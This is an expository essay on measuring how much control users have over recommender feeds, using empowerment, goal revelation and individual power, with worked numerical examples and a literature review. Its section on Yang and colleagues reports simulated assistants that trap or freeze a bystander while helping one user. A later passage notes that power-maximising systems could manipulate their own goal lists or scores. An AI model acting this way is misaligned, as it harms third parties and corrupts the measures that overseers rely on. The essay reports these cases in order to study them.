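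They therefore treated acting as a kind of communication. In information theory, a sender chooses a signal and a receiver gets a possibly garbled version of it. Here the signal is a sequence of n actions, A, and the received version is what the agent senses after the last one, S. The table of probabilities that connects them, p(s | a), is the *channel*. Empowerment is the channel's *capacity*:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

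I(A; S) is the *mutual information* between actions and outcomes. It equals H(S) − H(S | A), the entropy of the outcomes minus the average entropy that remains once we know the action. If the user presses the four buttons equally often, the obeying feed has 2 bits of outcome entropy and none left once we know the button, so the mutual information is 2 bits. The random feed also has 2 bits of outcome entropy, but knowing the button removes none of it, so the mutual information is 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

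Mutual information depends on the user's habits. Someone who always presses C in the obeying feed scores 0 bits, because neither their action nor the outcome varies. Capacity avoids this by taking the maximum mutual information over all ways of dividing presses between the buttons, so it measures what the feed allows regardless of what this user does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that the pattern of presses that produces the maximum is used to score the situation, and nobody has to behave that way.

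### When every action has one result

In a deterministic world, knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so H(S | A) is 0 and capacity is the largest possible H(S). Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, which the user can always arrange by choosing actions with the right probabilities. Capacity is therefore log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes, as Salge, Glackin and Polani show in their 2013 survey, also titled *Empowerment*. The narrowed feed has two outcomes and scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The relabelled feed has four and scores 2 bits for a user who has learned what the buttons do.

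For a recommender that always shows the top-scoring item, empowerment over the next item is the logarithm of the number of items the user can reach. The logarithm makes large losses look small. A user whose reachable films fall from 990 to 600 goes from 9.95 bits to 9.23, a loss of 0.72 bits, while a user whose reachable topics fall from four to two loses a full bit. An auditor who reports bits should probably report the count as well.

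### The sponsored feed, step by step

When the same action can have several results, finding the capacity requires searching for the best way to distribute the presses. The standard method is the *Blahut-Arimoto algorithm*, which works as follows for the sponsored feed.

1. Start with equal presses, 0.25 for each button. Topic A then appears with probability 0.40 and each of the others with probability 0.20.
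2. Score each button by how much its results differ from this overall mix. The score is the sum over topics of p(s | a) × log₂[p(s | a) / p(s)]. Button A always shows A, so it scores log₂(1/0.40) = 1.32. Button B scores 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) = 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.40, and so do C and D.
3. Multiply each button's probability by 2 to the power of its score. This gives 0.25 × 2.50 = 0.625 for A and 0.25 × 2.64 = 0.660 for each of the others. Divide by the total, 2.604, and the new probabilities are 0.240 for A and 0.253 for the others.
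4. Recalculate the topic mix and repeat until the result stops changing.

The probabilities settle at 0.230 for A and 0.257 for each of the other buttons, and every button then has a score of 1.381. The outcome entropy is now 1.937 bits, and knowing the button leaves 0.556 bits of entropy, so the capacity is 1.937 − 0.556 = 1.381 bits. Capacity always lies between the average score and the highest score, so the first round had already placed it between 1.38 and 1.40.

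| Design | Exposure entropy, buttons pressed equally often | Mean reachability | Empowerment | Equivalent number of freely chosen topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying | 2 bits | 1 | 2 bits | 4 |
| Random | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 bits | 1 |
| Narrowed | 0.81 bits | 0.5 | 1 bit | 2 |
| Relabelled | 2 bits | 1 | 2 bits | 4 |
| Sponsored | 1.92 bits | 0.85 | 1.38 bits | 2.6 |

The sponsored feed loses only 0.08 bits of exposure entropy but 0.62 bits of empowerment. Part of the empowerment loss is due to ambiguity, since topic A may appear because the user asked for it or because the platform intervened. The calculation treats the platform's interference like any other noise.

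If the platform fills a fifth of all rounds with a clearly marked advertisement, whichever button the user presses, the user gets the requested topic in 80% of rounds, down from 85% when the user presses each button equally often. Yet empowerment rises to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 bits, because nobody could mistake an advertisement for a response to button A. Capacity is higher when outcomes reliably differ according to the action, which is only loosely related to whether people get what they ask for.

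### What the user knows

The measure can partly account for users who do not know how the feed works. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent that knows the state of the world from one that knows its situation only roughly or not at all. They report a proof by Philippe Capdepuy that average empowerment cannot fall as the agent's knowledge increases.

For example, suppose a user has either the obeying feed or the relabelled one, with equal probability, and cannot tell which. Button A then shows A or B, button B shows B or C, and so on. The user can still reliably influence what they see by using only buttons A and C, since the first leads to A or B and the second to C or D. This gives them 1 bit of influence, the most any strategy can achieve. Once they find out which feed they have, they have 2 bits. An auditor could report both figures and treat the difference as the value of an explanation.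 The best-case reachability audits described earlier do not provide a figure for a user who does not know which feed they have.

### Users who react as they go

The 2005 definition is "open-loop", meaning that the agent chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance and looks only at the end result. People do not use feeds this way. For example, an app might have two clearly labelled buttons, one for sport and one for music, and swap their positions at random each time it opens. A user who had to choose left or right before opening the app would get a random topic either way, so the original formula would give 0 bits for the topic. But a user who reads the labels first can get whichever topic they want, which ought to count as 1 bit.

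*Directed information*, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take from work by James Massey in 1990, deals with this. It adds up one term for each step t:

I(A₁, …, A_t; S_t | S₀, …, S_{t−1}).

Each term measures how much information the actions so far give about the new state, given the states the user has already seen. Empowerment is the largest total that any way of acting can produce, where each action may depend on what came before it. In the example, the first step contributes 0 bits because the user cannot affect the position of the buttons. The second contributes 1 bit because, given the labels, the press determines the topic.

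*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) also starts from this version, on the grounds that it is more general. Salge and colleagues expected that including feedback would make little difference in most settings and would make the computation much harder. Leaving feedback out seems risky for a recommender, because what users do next usually depends on what they have just been shown.

### Horizon and state

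A longer horizon can reveal influence that a single step misses. In the earlier gardening example, the user has 0 bits of influence over the next video and 1 bit over the one after that. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, found the same pattern in a small simulated world, where one rule change left one-step empowerment unchanged but raised empowerment over two or more steps. Influence also has an upper limit. Four buttons carry at most 2 bits per press, so under any design a user needs at least ten presses to choose freely among a million items.

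The figure also depends on whether the outcome is the last state or the whole sequence. Over ten rounds, the obeying feed scores 2 bits if we count only the final topic and 20 bits if we count all ten. Two scores are comparable only if they use the same window and the same kind of outcome.

The choice of state variable can matter even more. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It differs only if the state includes the feeling of the hand moving, and not just which page is open. Similarly, if the random feed keeps a list of recent button presses and the auditor counts that list as part of the outcome, the feed's score rises from 0 to 2 bits, because users can reliably influence the record of what they did. The full state of a recommender, as defined earlier, includes the user's history, so an audit of influence over recommendations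 has to leave the history out of the outcome.

If a recommender represents users as points in a continuous space, a user who could move freely in it would have infinite capacity without noise, because they could reach infinitely many distinguishable positions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the usual remedy for continuous systems, which is to select the components of the state that matter and add noise to the sensor. Choosing the amount of noise means deciding how different two outcomes must be to count as distinct.

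### What an audit of a recommender would have to settle

A limited literature search found no calculation of empowerment for a trained or deployed recommender. The nearest work is the reachability audit by Dean and colleagues, whose results can be converted into bits only for the simplest kind of recommender. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues computed capacity for 50,000 randomly generated situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes, rather than for a real platform.

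A user's measured capacity depends on which actions the audit includes. If it counts pauses on a video to the tenth of a second, it includes many distinguishable actions that users rarely intend. Including only searches, ratings and settings gives a lower but more meaningful figure. Removing actions can never raise capacity, so this figure is a lower bound on the capacity of the full set of actions.

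The outcome could be the items shown, the items consumed or something later in the user's life. Items shown are the easiest to observe and the most directly under the platform's control. Items consumed also depend on the user's power to refuse. If the random feed lets users skip whatever appears, they can always choose whether to watch, which gives them 1 bit of influence even though the platform ignores every request. People may care most about later outcomes, such as whether someone learns a language or changes their political views, but these take years to observe and can't be measured with test accounts.

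The horizon has to suit the outcome, but long horizons quickly become unmanageable. Pressing one of four buttons twenty times allows about a trillion sequences. In practice an auditor would have to test only a few strategies, such as searching for a topic every day for a week, and group the results into broad categories. Both simplifications lower the true capacity of the channel under test, so the result is again a lower bound.

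The remaining problem is how to fill in the table of probabilities. Logs are easy to collect but can mislead, because empowerment concerns what actions cause. Salge and colleagues accept observed data only where nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, and the outcome does not influence the action. Suppose a platform shows news every morning and comedy every evening, whatever anyone presses, and users happen to press "news" in the morning and "comedy" in the evening. The presses match the programming perfectly, so an estimate from the log would be 1 bit of influence, when the real figure is 0. In a related test by Tsiokos, the result was 1 bit for a model that wrongly treated an outside schedule as the agent's own choice, and 0 for the correct model. Logs can also lead to underestimates of influence, since they contain little information about actions that people seldom take.

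Test accounts avoid much of this. An auditor can set up many similar accounts, assign each one a strategy at random, record what the platform shows them and run Blahut-Arimoto on the resulting table. Random assignment rules out a common cause such as the time of day, but chance differences can still look like influence. If an auditor presses each button of the random feed ten times, these differences will add about 0.2 bits to the estimate on average, falling to about 0.02 bits with a hundred presses of each. Small samples therefore raise the estimate while short lists of strategies lower it, and an audit should report how large each effect might be. To check for the effect of chance, the auditor can shuffle the strategy labels at random and recalculate, since any influence that remains is due to chance.

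### Empowerment as a test of interfaces

Researchers in human-computer interaction have taken the measure further than those who study recommenders. Trendafilov and Murray-Smith (2013), in *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control*, start with a window that has an OK button and a Cancel button. If both work, the user has 1 bit. If Cancel has the effect of OK one time in ten, this drops to 0.76 bits. If each button leads to either result half the time, the user has 0 bits, despite still having two buttons to choose from. (The paper gives its figures in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits.)

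They then asked twelve people to steer a car along a moving road on a phone, using left, right and neutral controls. Each person played three two-minute versions. The first had no added disturbance and an empowerment of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The second added random movement, which reduced empowerment to 0.49 bits. The third also delayed the display by ten steps, about a third of a second, which reduced it further, to 0.06 bits. Participants made significantly fewer errors and spent less time off the road in the first version than in either of the others. Nine of the twelve liked it best, and seven liked the third version least. When control got worse, four participants reduced their effort by nearly 20% and three increased it by 20% or more.

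In this experiment, ranking the three versions by empowerment gave the same order as ranking them by people's performance and frustration. But any measure that falls when noise and delay increase would give that order too, and three versions are too few to tell such measures apart. The participants also had a fixed goal, to stay on the road, whereas empowerment is appealing because it works when the goal is unknown.

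In *Empowerment as a metric for Optimization in HCI*, Trendafilov, Murray-Smith and Polani (2015) later proposed empowerment as a general criterion for interface design. Designers could calculate it before running user studies to find the level of delay or error at which the user's control begins to fall sharply. They acknowledge that the calculation needs a model of how the system responds, and that more accurate models require more resources. A platform already has such a model in its own recommender, so it could run these calculations more easily than an outside auditor. It would still need a model of what happens after an item appears on the screen.

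### Influence over the world and over the screen

Klyubin and colleagues deliberately count only influence that the agent can perceive. If someone can make a particular neuron fire but never notices any result, this adds nothing to their score, even if a neurosurgeon could see the effect. On a platform, this leaves out a good deal of a user's influence. Their ratings may change what strangers see, and their clicks may change what advertisers know about them, without visibly changing their own screen.

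*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026), a working draft, treats the two kinds of influence separately and bounds the difference between them. Let V be a fact about the world and W be what the agent observes of it. The capacity from actions to V can exceed the capacity from actions to W by at most the largest value, over all ways of acting, of H(V | W), the uncertainty about the fact that remains after the observation. The capacity from actions to W can exceed the capacity from actions to V by at most the largest value of H(W | V).

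If a button labelled "stop using my location" changes the message on the screen but not the data the platform uses, the user has 1 bit of influence over what they observe and 0 bits over the data. If it changes the data but not the screen, the figures are reversed. These are the largest gaps possible with a yes-or-no setting, which allows at most 1 bit of influence over each. An outside test that records only the screen would give the first button the maximum score, even though it has no effect on the data.

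Csaky also shows when it is safe to improve one kind of influence by maximising the other. The two scores must be close in every design the platform might choose, not just the current one, because maximising one score may lead to a design where they differ widely. If the scores, scaled from 0 to 1, are always within ε of each other, the design that scores highest on one is within 2ε of the highest possible score on the other.

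If everything between a user and a system passes through an interface with a capacity of b bits, the influence of the user's actions on what they see and the influence of what they see on their actions can add up to at most b bits. When b is very small, increasing one may therefore require reducing the other. These results are theorems about simplified models, which Csaky tested on small artificial problems, so they identify what a platform audit should check but don't show how large the gaps are in practice.

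### One person's influence at another's expense

Empowerment is measured for one person at a time, and increasing it for a user can reduce it for someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in simulated rooms of 5 × 5 squares containing walls, movable boxes and three characters. A user and a bystander each walked towards their own goals, which moved elsewhere once reached. The third character, an assistant, moved boxes and learned by trial and error to help only the user.

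The researchers trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment over the next three steps and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each level of the assistant's abilities.

| What the assistant can do | Bystander loses when the assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Bystander loses when the assistant infers the user's goal |
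|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by pushing boxes towards the bystander's goal and then standing on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because letting them out didn't help the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever they tried to move near the user. The 96% figure applies to assistants that inferred goals, and Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistants already assumed in their calculations that the bystander moved randomly, so they had less reason to freeze anyone. The difference between the two kinds of assistant was statistically significant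 only for the two most capable versions.

The percentages count any fall in empowerment, however small, so they measure how often bystanders lost influence but not how much. The baseline is random behaviour, which can block or free people by accident. The study defines empowerment by the mutual information that people's actual behaviour produces, not by capacity. This measure can fall when behaviour becomes more uniform, even if no option has disappeared, as with the user who always presses C. Some cases, such as the frozen bystander, clearly involve a loss of options, but the overall rates may include others that do not.

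Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 of 110 layouts, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint version increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The share of harmful layouts was much higher than in the main experiment, so the 52% may not apply to ordinary layouts. The approach also requires setting a weight for each person and knowing what each can do.

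Users and creators compete for influence over the same limited space. Suppose a creator who makes videos on topic A can pay to turn the obeying feed into the sponsored feed. Every user's empowerment then drops from 2 bits to 1.38. The creator previously had no influence over what a user pressing D would see. Payment now turns D into A one time in five, which gives the creator 0.11 bits of influence in a single round. A filter that lets users block paid videos would restore their 2 bits and remove the creator's 0.11.

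The sum of such figures does not measure the platform's total empowerment. Bits measure how many outcomes a person can choose between, not how many other people those outcomes affect. The creator makes one yes-or-no decision, so their influence cannot exceed 1 bit, even if the decision affects a million feeds. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* also warns that the single-agent definition does not extend directly to several agents who interact, and on a platform each person's influence depends on what the others are doing.

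A platform that reports only its users' empowerment could therefore improve its score by making creators powerless, and one that reports only creators' empowerment could improve its score by making users powerless. Reporting a separate figure for each group would at least make the tradeoff visible. Whether the tradeoff is acceptable depends on who loses influence and what they were using it for. A count of bits doesn't capture this, because a spammer who can no longer get into people's feeds and a new musician whom nobody can discover may have lost the same number.

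## Counting the goals a user could attain

One way to consider what people would do with their influence is to list goals and count how many a user could attain. This comes closer to what most people mean by having options, but the result depends on which goals are listed. Economists had already argued about whether a person with more options always has more freedom, which is a simpler form of the problem.

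### Is freedom a number of options?

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ranked *opportunity sets*, the sets of options from which a person can choose, by the freedom they offer. They proposed three conditions, which Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, writes out as formulas. If the options are the topics a feed lets a user choose, the conditions are:

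- All sets with a single option offer equal freedom. A feed with only topic A is level with a feed with only topic B, because neither leaves any choice.
- Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

These conditions leave only one possible ranking, by the number of options. The first condition ranks A alone and B alone equally, so {A, C} and {B, C} must also rank equally when C is added to both. Repeating this with other topics shows that all pairs rank equally. The second condition puts {A, B} above {A}, and adding C to both puts {A, B, C} above {A, C}. Because all pairs rank equally, every set of three ranks above every pair. The same steps work for sets of any size.

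Pattanaik and Xu call this way of counting "naive", though they also call their conditions plausible. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the conditions. An objection associated with Sen is that trivial or worthless options should not count as much as valuable ones. On this view the first condition is wrong, since a person whose only option is a decent job has more freedom worth having than one whose only option is a scam.

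Near-duplicates are a problem for the third condition. Suppose one feed offers only a video of a volcano erupting and another offers only a cookery lesson. If both feeds add a video of the same eruption from another angle, they are still equal under the third condition, even though the first now offers two views of one volcano and the second offers a volcano and a cookery lesson.

Ryan surveys several replacements for plain counting. A later rule by Pattanaik and Xu groups similar options and counts the groups. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) treats options as points in space and also considers their range, which she measures by their convex hull. This is the same shape that earlier determined which films could come first. An option inside the hull adds nothing to the range, so the comedy-drama would add nothing even if the user could get it whenever they liked.

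Another family of rules ranks a set by its best option. Under these rules, a feed with nothing but topic C is as good as one that obeys the user, if the user wants only C. This makes freedom depend entirely on what the person wants now. A compromise is to value a set by how well it would serve each of several preferences the person might have. Ryan warns that attempts to combine many preferences into one ranking often end in impossibility results, as in social choice theory.

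### Capabilities and recommenders

The earlier distinction between functionings (what people manage to do or be) and capabilities comes from Sen's *capability approach*, which also gives a reason to treat some options as more important than others. *From Utility to Capability* (2022), a paper on privacy technology, quotes Sen's definition of a *basic capability* as the ability to satisfy crucially important functionings up to a minimally adequate level. The ability to avoid premature death is one example. On a platform, the ability to find a job vacancy might reasonably count as basic, unlike the ability to find another cat video.

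*From Engagement to Empowerment*, a 2026 conference paper, applies the capability approach to recommender systems. It matches the parts of a recommender to the approach's concepts, in reply to critics who find the approach too abstract for engineers. It argues that work on fairness, diversity and transparency has been fragmented because each project tends to deal with one stage of the system, and that capabilities could give these projects a common purpose. It also calls for evaluating recommenders on more than engagement and involving users in their design.

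According to Pettit (2001), the philosopher G. A. Cohen accused Sen of an "athletic" image of the person, in which people fare well only through their own active choice and effort. This criticism is relevant here because people use recommenders partly to avoid choosing. A measure based on goals can allow for this if its list of goals includes "hear something good without searching".

### Individual power

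Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham quantified this idea in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and revised the metric in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They proposed it as an objective for AI systems that assist people, but an auditor can also use it to score a feed. The metric has two stages.

The first stage calculates a *goal-attainment capability*, C, for each goal, which is the probability that the user would attain the goal if they pursued it, reduced for delay. C is 1 if the current state meets the goal and 0 if the process ends without the goal being attained. Otherwise, C is γ times the average of C over the possible next states, where γ is a number slightly below 1. In the feed that shows gardening videos only after two searches, a γ of 0.9 gives a capability of 0.9² = 0.81 for seeing one. A user who never searches for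 gardening has the same capability, because C is calculated as if they did.

Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of this formula from axioms. The axioms require, for example, that capability depend only on the probabilities of different courses of events and be zero only when the goal is out of reach. Other formulas also satisfy the axioms, and the authors say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

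The second stage combines the capabilities into *individual power*:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all goals g on the list and ζ is a fixed exponent. If a user can attain k goals with certainty and no others, their power is log₂ k bits, whatever ζ is.

The axioms for this stage largely determine the formula. Renaming the goals must not change power, and raising any capability must raise it. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which of them ranks higher, and adding an unattainable goal must not change power. These requirements force the formula to be a function of a sum with one term per goal. Delaying every goal equally must not change the ranking of two situations, so each term must be C raised to some exponent. When someone takes part in two unrelated activities, their total power must be the sum of their power in each, which is why the formula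 takes a logarithm.

The remaining axiom, a preference for reliability, requires power to increase when some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. For example, suppose one user can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two further outcomes. The first user has two goals with a capability of 1 each, and the second has four with a capability of 1/2 each. At ζ = 1 both sums are 2, so both users have 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham think the first user has more power. The formula gives this result only if ζ is greater than 1, because the second user's sum, 4 × (1/2)^ζ, is then below 2. At ζ = 2 that sum is 1, so the second user has 0 bits.

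The argument for setting ζ to exactly 2 is weaker. If a user fully controls which of k outcomes occurs, power is log₂ k. If all k are equally likely whatever the user does, power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham regard these as opposite cases and want their scores to be equally far from zero, which requires ζ = 2. Someone who doesn't value this symmetry could reasonably choose 1.5.

### Scoring the feed by goals

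For the four-topic feed, suppose the possible goals are to see topic A, B, C or D in the next round. The user has attained none of them at the start, and we ignore the discount for delay.

| Design | Capability for A, B, C, D | Sum of squares | Individual power at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Random | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | −2 bits |
| Narrowed | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 bit |
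| Relabelled, user knows the shift | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Relabelled, user trusts the labels | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | minus infinity |
| Sponsored | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.92 | 1.55 bits |

This is the first measure to detect the misleading labels. It ranks the other designs in the same order as empowerment does, although the numbers differ. The random feed's score is negative because of the choice of exponent, and would be 0 bits at ζ = 1.

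Heitzig and Potham avoid scores of minus infinity by requiring that every state satisfy at least one goal on the list. If we add a goal that the user has already attained, such as having the app open, every sum rises by 1. The score is then 0 bits for the trusting user of the relabelled feed, 0.32 for the random feed and 2.32 for the obeying feed. The order is unchanged, but a reader who saw only the new scores might think that the random feed gives its users a little control.

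The length of the window matters much more. If the goal is to see a given topic at least once in ten rounds, the probability in the random feed is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.94 for each topic, and individual power rises from −2 bits to 1.83, almost as high as in the obeying feed. Whether a user who waits for luck counts as having power therefore depends on which goals are listed. The random feed scores low if the list includes "see C now", but not if it includes only "see C eventually".

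Heitzig and Potham also combine power across people, which bears on the conflict between users and creators. Their total is −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is each person's power in bits, the sum runs over people, and a higher ξ gives more protection to those with little power. If a user and a creator each have 1 bit and ξ is 1, the total is 0. If the user falls to 0 bits, the total is negative however much the creator gains. They acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme. The formula settles the tradeoff between users and creators only because it includes a moral judgement about inequality.

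### From attainment to influence

Individual power and empowerment are both in bits, yet they have quite different definitions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect them through goal revelation, the information that the course of events gives an observer about the user's goal (formally, the mutual information between the two). They prove that, for any situation,

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actual behaviour ≤ empowerment,

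where the floor is a number calculated from individual power.

To understand the floor, imagine an observer who assumes that users wanted whatever they got. If users usually attain their goals, the observer is usually right, so the outcomes must carry information about the goals. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a limit on the observer's error rate, e, into a minimum amount of information:

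floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^I / N.

Here N is the number of goals and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. In the sponsored feed, 2^I is 2.92, so e is 1 − 2.92/4 = 0.27 and the floor is 2 − 0.84 − 0.43 = 0.73 bits. Once e reaches the error rate of a blind guess, the floor is zero. The argument works only if all goals are equally likely and no course of events satisfies two of them.

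The middle inequality holds because a goal can affect events only through what the user does. The last holds because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of behaving, and the user's actual behaviour is one of them. The work is a preprint, and its authors disclose that an AI model carried out the derivations, but the proofs combine known results, which is reassuring.

The figures below assume that users press the button named after the topic they want, except for the user who knows about the shift.

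| Design | Floor | Goal revelation | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Random | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Narrowed | 0.21 bits | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Relabelled, user knows the shift | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Relabelled, user trusts the labels | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Sponsored | 0.73 bits | 1.38 bits | 1.38 bits |

Goal revelation can fall short for two reasons. The first, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call *policy-trajectory ambiguity*, is that different behaviours lead to the same outcome. In the narrowed feed, people who want B, C or D press different buttons but all get B, so the outcome doesn't show which one they wanted. The second, *goal-policy aliasing*, is that people with different goals behave identically, as when jazz fans and blues fans both have to press "music". If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour,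 the outcomes can reveal at most 1 bit about a user's goal. A designer would fix ambiguity by making the existing buttons work and aliasing by adding buttons.

The theorem implies a loss of privacy. As users become able to reliably attain more of their goals, the minimum that anyone who can see the outcomes learns about what they want also rises.

### Influence that serves no goal

The inequalities do not hold in reverse. To show that high empowerment guarantees nothing about goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. At each step, the person can try to enter a room, flip one of seven switches, or wait. An assistant decides whether the doors or the switches work.

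If the assistant enables the switches and blocks the doors, the person has eight distinguishable actions at each step. Three steps allow 8³ = 512 possible sequences, so empowerment is 9 bits, but the person cannot enter any room. If the assistant enables the doors and freezes the switches, the person can enter any of the four rooms at step one, two or three, or never enter one. That gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible courses of events, so empowerment is only 3.70 bits, but the person can attain any goal with certainty. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore enable the useless switches. With more switches or more steps, the difference in empowerment between the two choices would grow without limit.

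A platform could do something similar by offering dozens of colour schemes and layouts while ignoring every request for a topic. Defenders of empowerment can reply that an auditor should leave colour schemes out of the outcome, just as an audit of recommendations has to leave out the user's history. This works, but the auditor then has to decide which outcomes matter to users, which amounts to listing their goals.

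An interface can also have high goal revelation without giving users what they want. Suppose an interface with two goals gives users what they want 90% of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for everyone. Its goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because an observer learns the goal 90% of the time and learns nothing otherwise. If the two results are swapped, users get either the result they didn't want or a failure, so the success rate drops from 90% to 0%. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out the goal just as well.

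The relabelled feed is the same case with four topics. Goal revelation, like any measure that stays the same when the labels change, cannot detect it, so a platform that reported only goal revelation could claim a perfect score for a feed that always showed people the wrong thing.

### How often the measures agree

These examples are deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every action led to each of five outcomes with random probabilities. On average, the states had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits.

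They then checked whether the measures chose the same best state within each environment. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and the state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%. The paper's comparison to a coin flip understates this agreement, because two unrelated measures would choose the same one of 50 states only 2% of the time. When the choices differed, they were usually close. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

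This agreement may not hold on a real platform. In the simulation, every outcome was a goal and no labels were wrong, so neither of the failures above could occur. Agreement also weakened as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew, and even the largest version had only twelve actions and eight outcomes. The simulation did not test the measure Heitzig and Potham recommend, because it used ζ = 1 and their preference for reliability requires a higher value.

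### A floor that logs could supply

Capabilities are hard to estimate from logs because they concern goals that users may not have pursued. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore give a second floor for goal revelation, based on two averages. P is the share of sessions in which users attain the goal they are pursuing. K is the average number of goals on the list that a session satisfies, whether or not the user wanted them, so K/N is the success rate to expect by chance. Goals may overlap. The floor is

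P log₂[P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)].

In the sponsored feed, users who want A always succeed and the others succeed 80% of the time, so P is 0.85. Each round satisfies exactly one of the four goals, so K/N is 0.25. The floor is 0.85 × log₂ 3.4 + 0.15 × log₂ 0.2 = 1.50 − 0.35 = 1.15 bits, below the true figure of 1.38. For the random feed, P equals the chance rate and the floor is 0.

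The floor can be positive even when users never get what they are after. For people who trust the labels of the relabelled feed, P is 0 but the floor is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.42 bits, because consistently missing a goal also reveals something about it. An auditor therefore has to check that P is above the chance rate. P is probably the more useful number to publish, since it directly measures whether people get what they are after.

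The calculation also requires knowing which goal the user was pursuing in each session, which is harder to find out because ordinary logs do not record it. A platform could ask a sample of users, but those who have learned that the narrowed feed never shows C or D may have stopped asking for them. Everyone in the sample would then want A or B and get it, and P would be 1. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that the floor should be used only to monitor a system, because training a system to raise its own score would corrupt the measurement.

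### Who draws up the list

Sen repeatedly declined to endorse a fixed list of capabilities, according to *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020). The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed ten general capabilities for communities to adapt to local conditions. Critics reply that if a community's discussion ends without an agreed list, the public has no standard to check anyone against.

Heitzig and Potham try to avoid the argument by including almost anything a person might want. They suggest deriving the goals from what language models have learned about people in general, without data on any individual. But their axiom that renaming goals makes no difference gives every goal equal weight, so a fourth cat video counts as much as a job vacancy. The objection to counting options associated with Sen therefore applies to counting goals too. They mention that one could weight goals by how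 likely people are to hold them, but on a platform those weights would partly reflect wants the platform had shaped.

The list is also open to manipulation. If it contains only topics A and B, the narrowed feed and the obeying feed both score 1 bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a system built to maximise people's power could manipulate its own list in this way. An auditor would do better to finalise the list before examining the feed, and to publish it.

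### How finely to split the goals

People who agree on what matters can still divide it into goals differently. Suppose the list replaces topic B with ten subtopics, and both the obeying feed and the narrowed feed let users choose among them. The obeying feed then serves 13 goals and scores 3.70 bits, while the narrowed feed serves 11 and scores 3.46. Losing topics C and D now lowers the score by 0.24 bits instead of 1. A platform could hide the loss of local news by listing every football club as a separate goal. Grouping similar goals before counting them would help, as Pattanaik and Xu's later rule does for options, but somebody still has to judge which goals are similar.

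An appendix to *A Fair Objective* suggests treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. In the switches example, this would bring back the problem that the list solved, because the useless switches would again score higher than the working doors. The person can produce 64 arrangements of the switches within three steps, which gives log₂ 64 = 6 bits. With the doors working instead, they can reach only five states, the four rooms and the starting point, which gives 2.32 bits. Heitzig and Potham had themselves rejected single states as goals in the 2025 paper, because the resulting list behaves badly when the model of the world becomes more detailed.

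### How much depends on the modelled user

The relabelled feed scores either 2 bits or minus infinity, depending on what we assume about the user. A model that allows for learning gives less extreme results. If γ is 0.9 and the user works out the shift after one wrong result, they get their topic in the second round. Their power is then 1.39 bits, less than the 1.70 bits in the obeying feed because they wasted one round.

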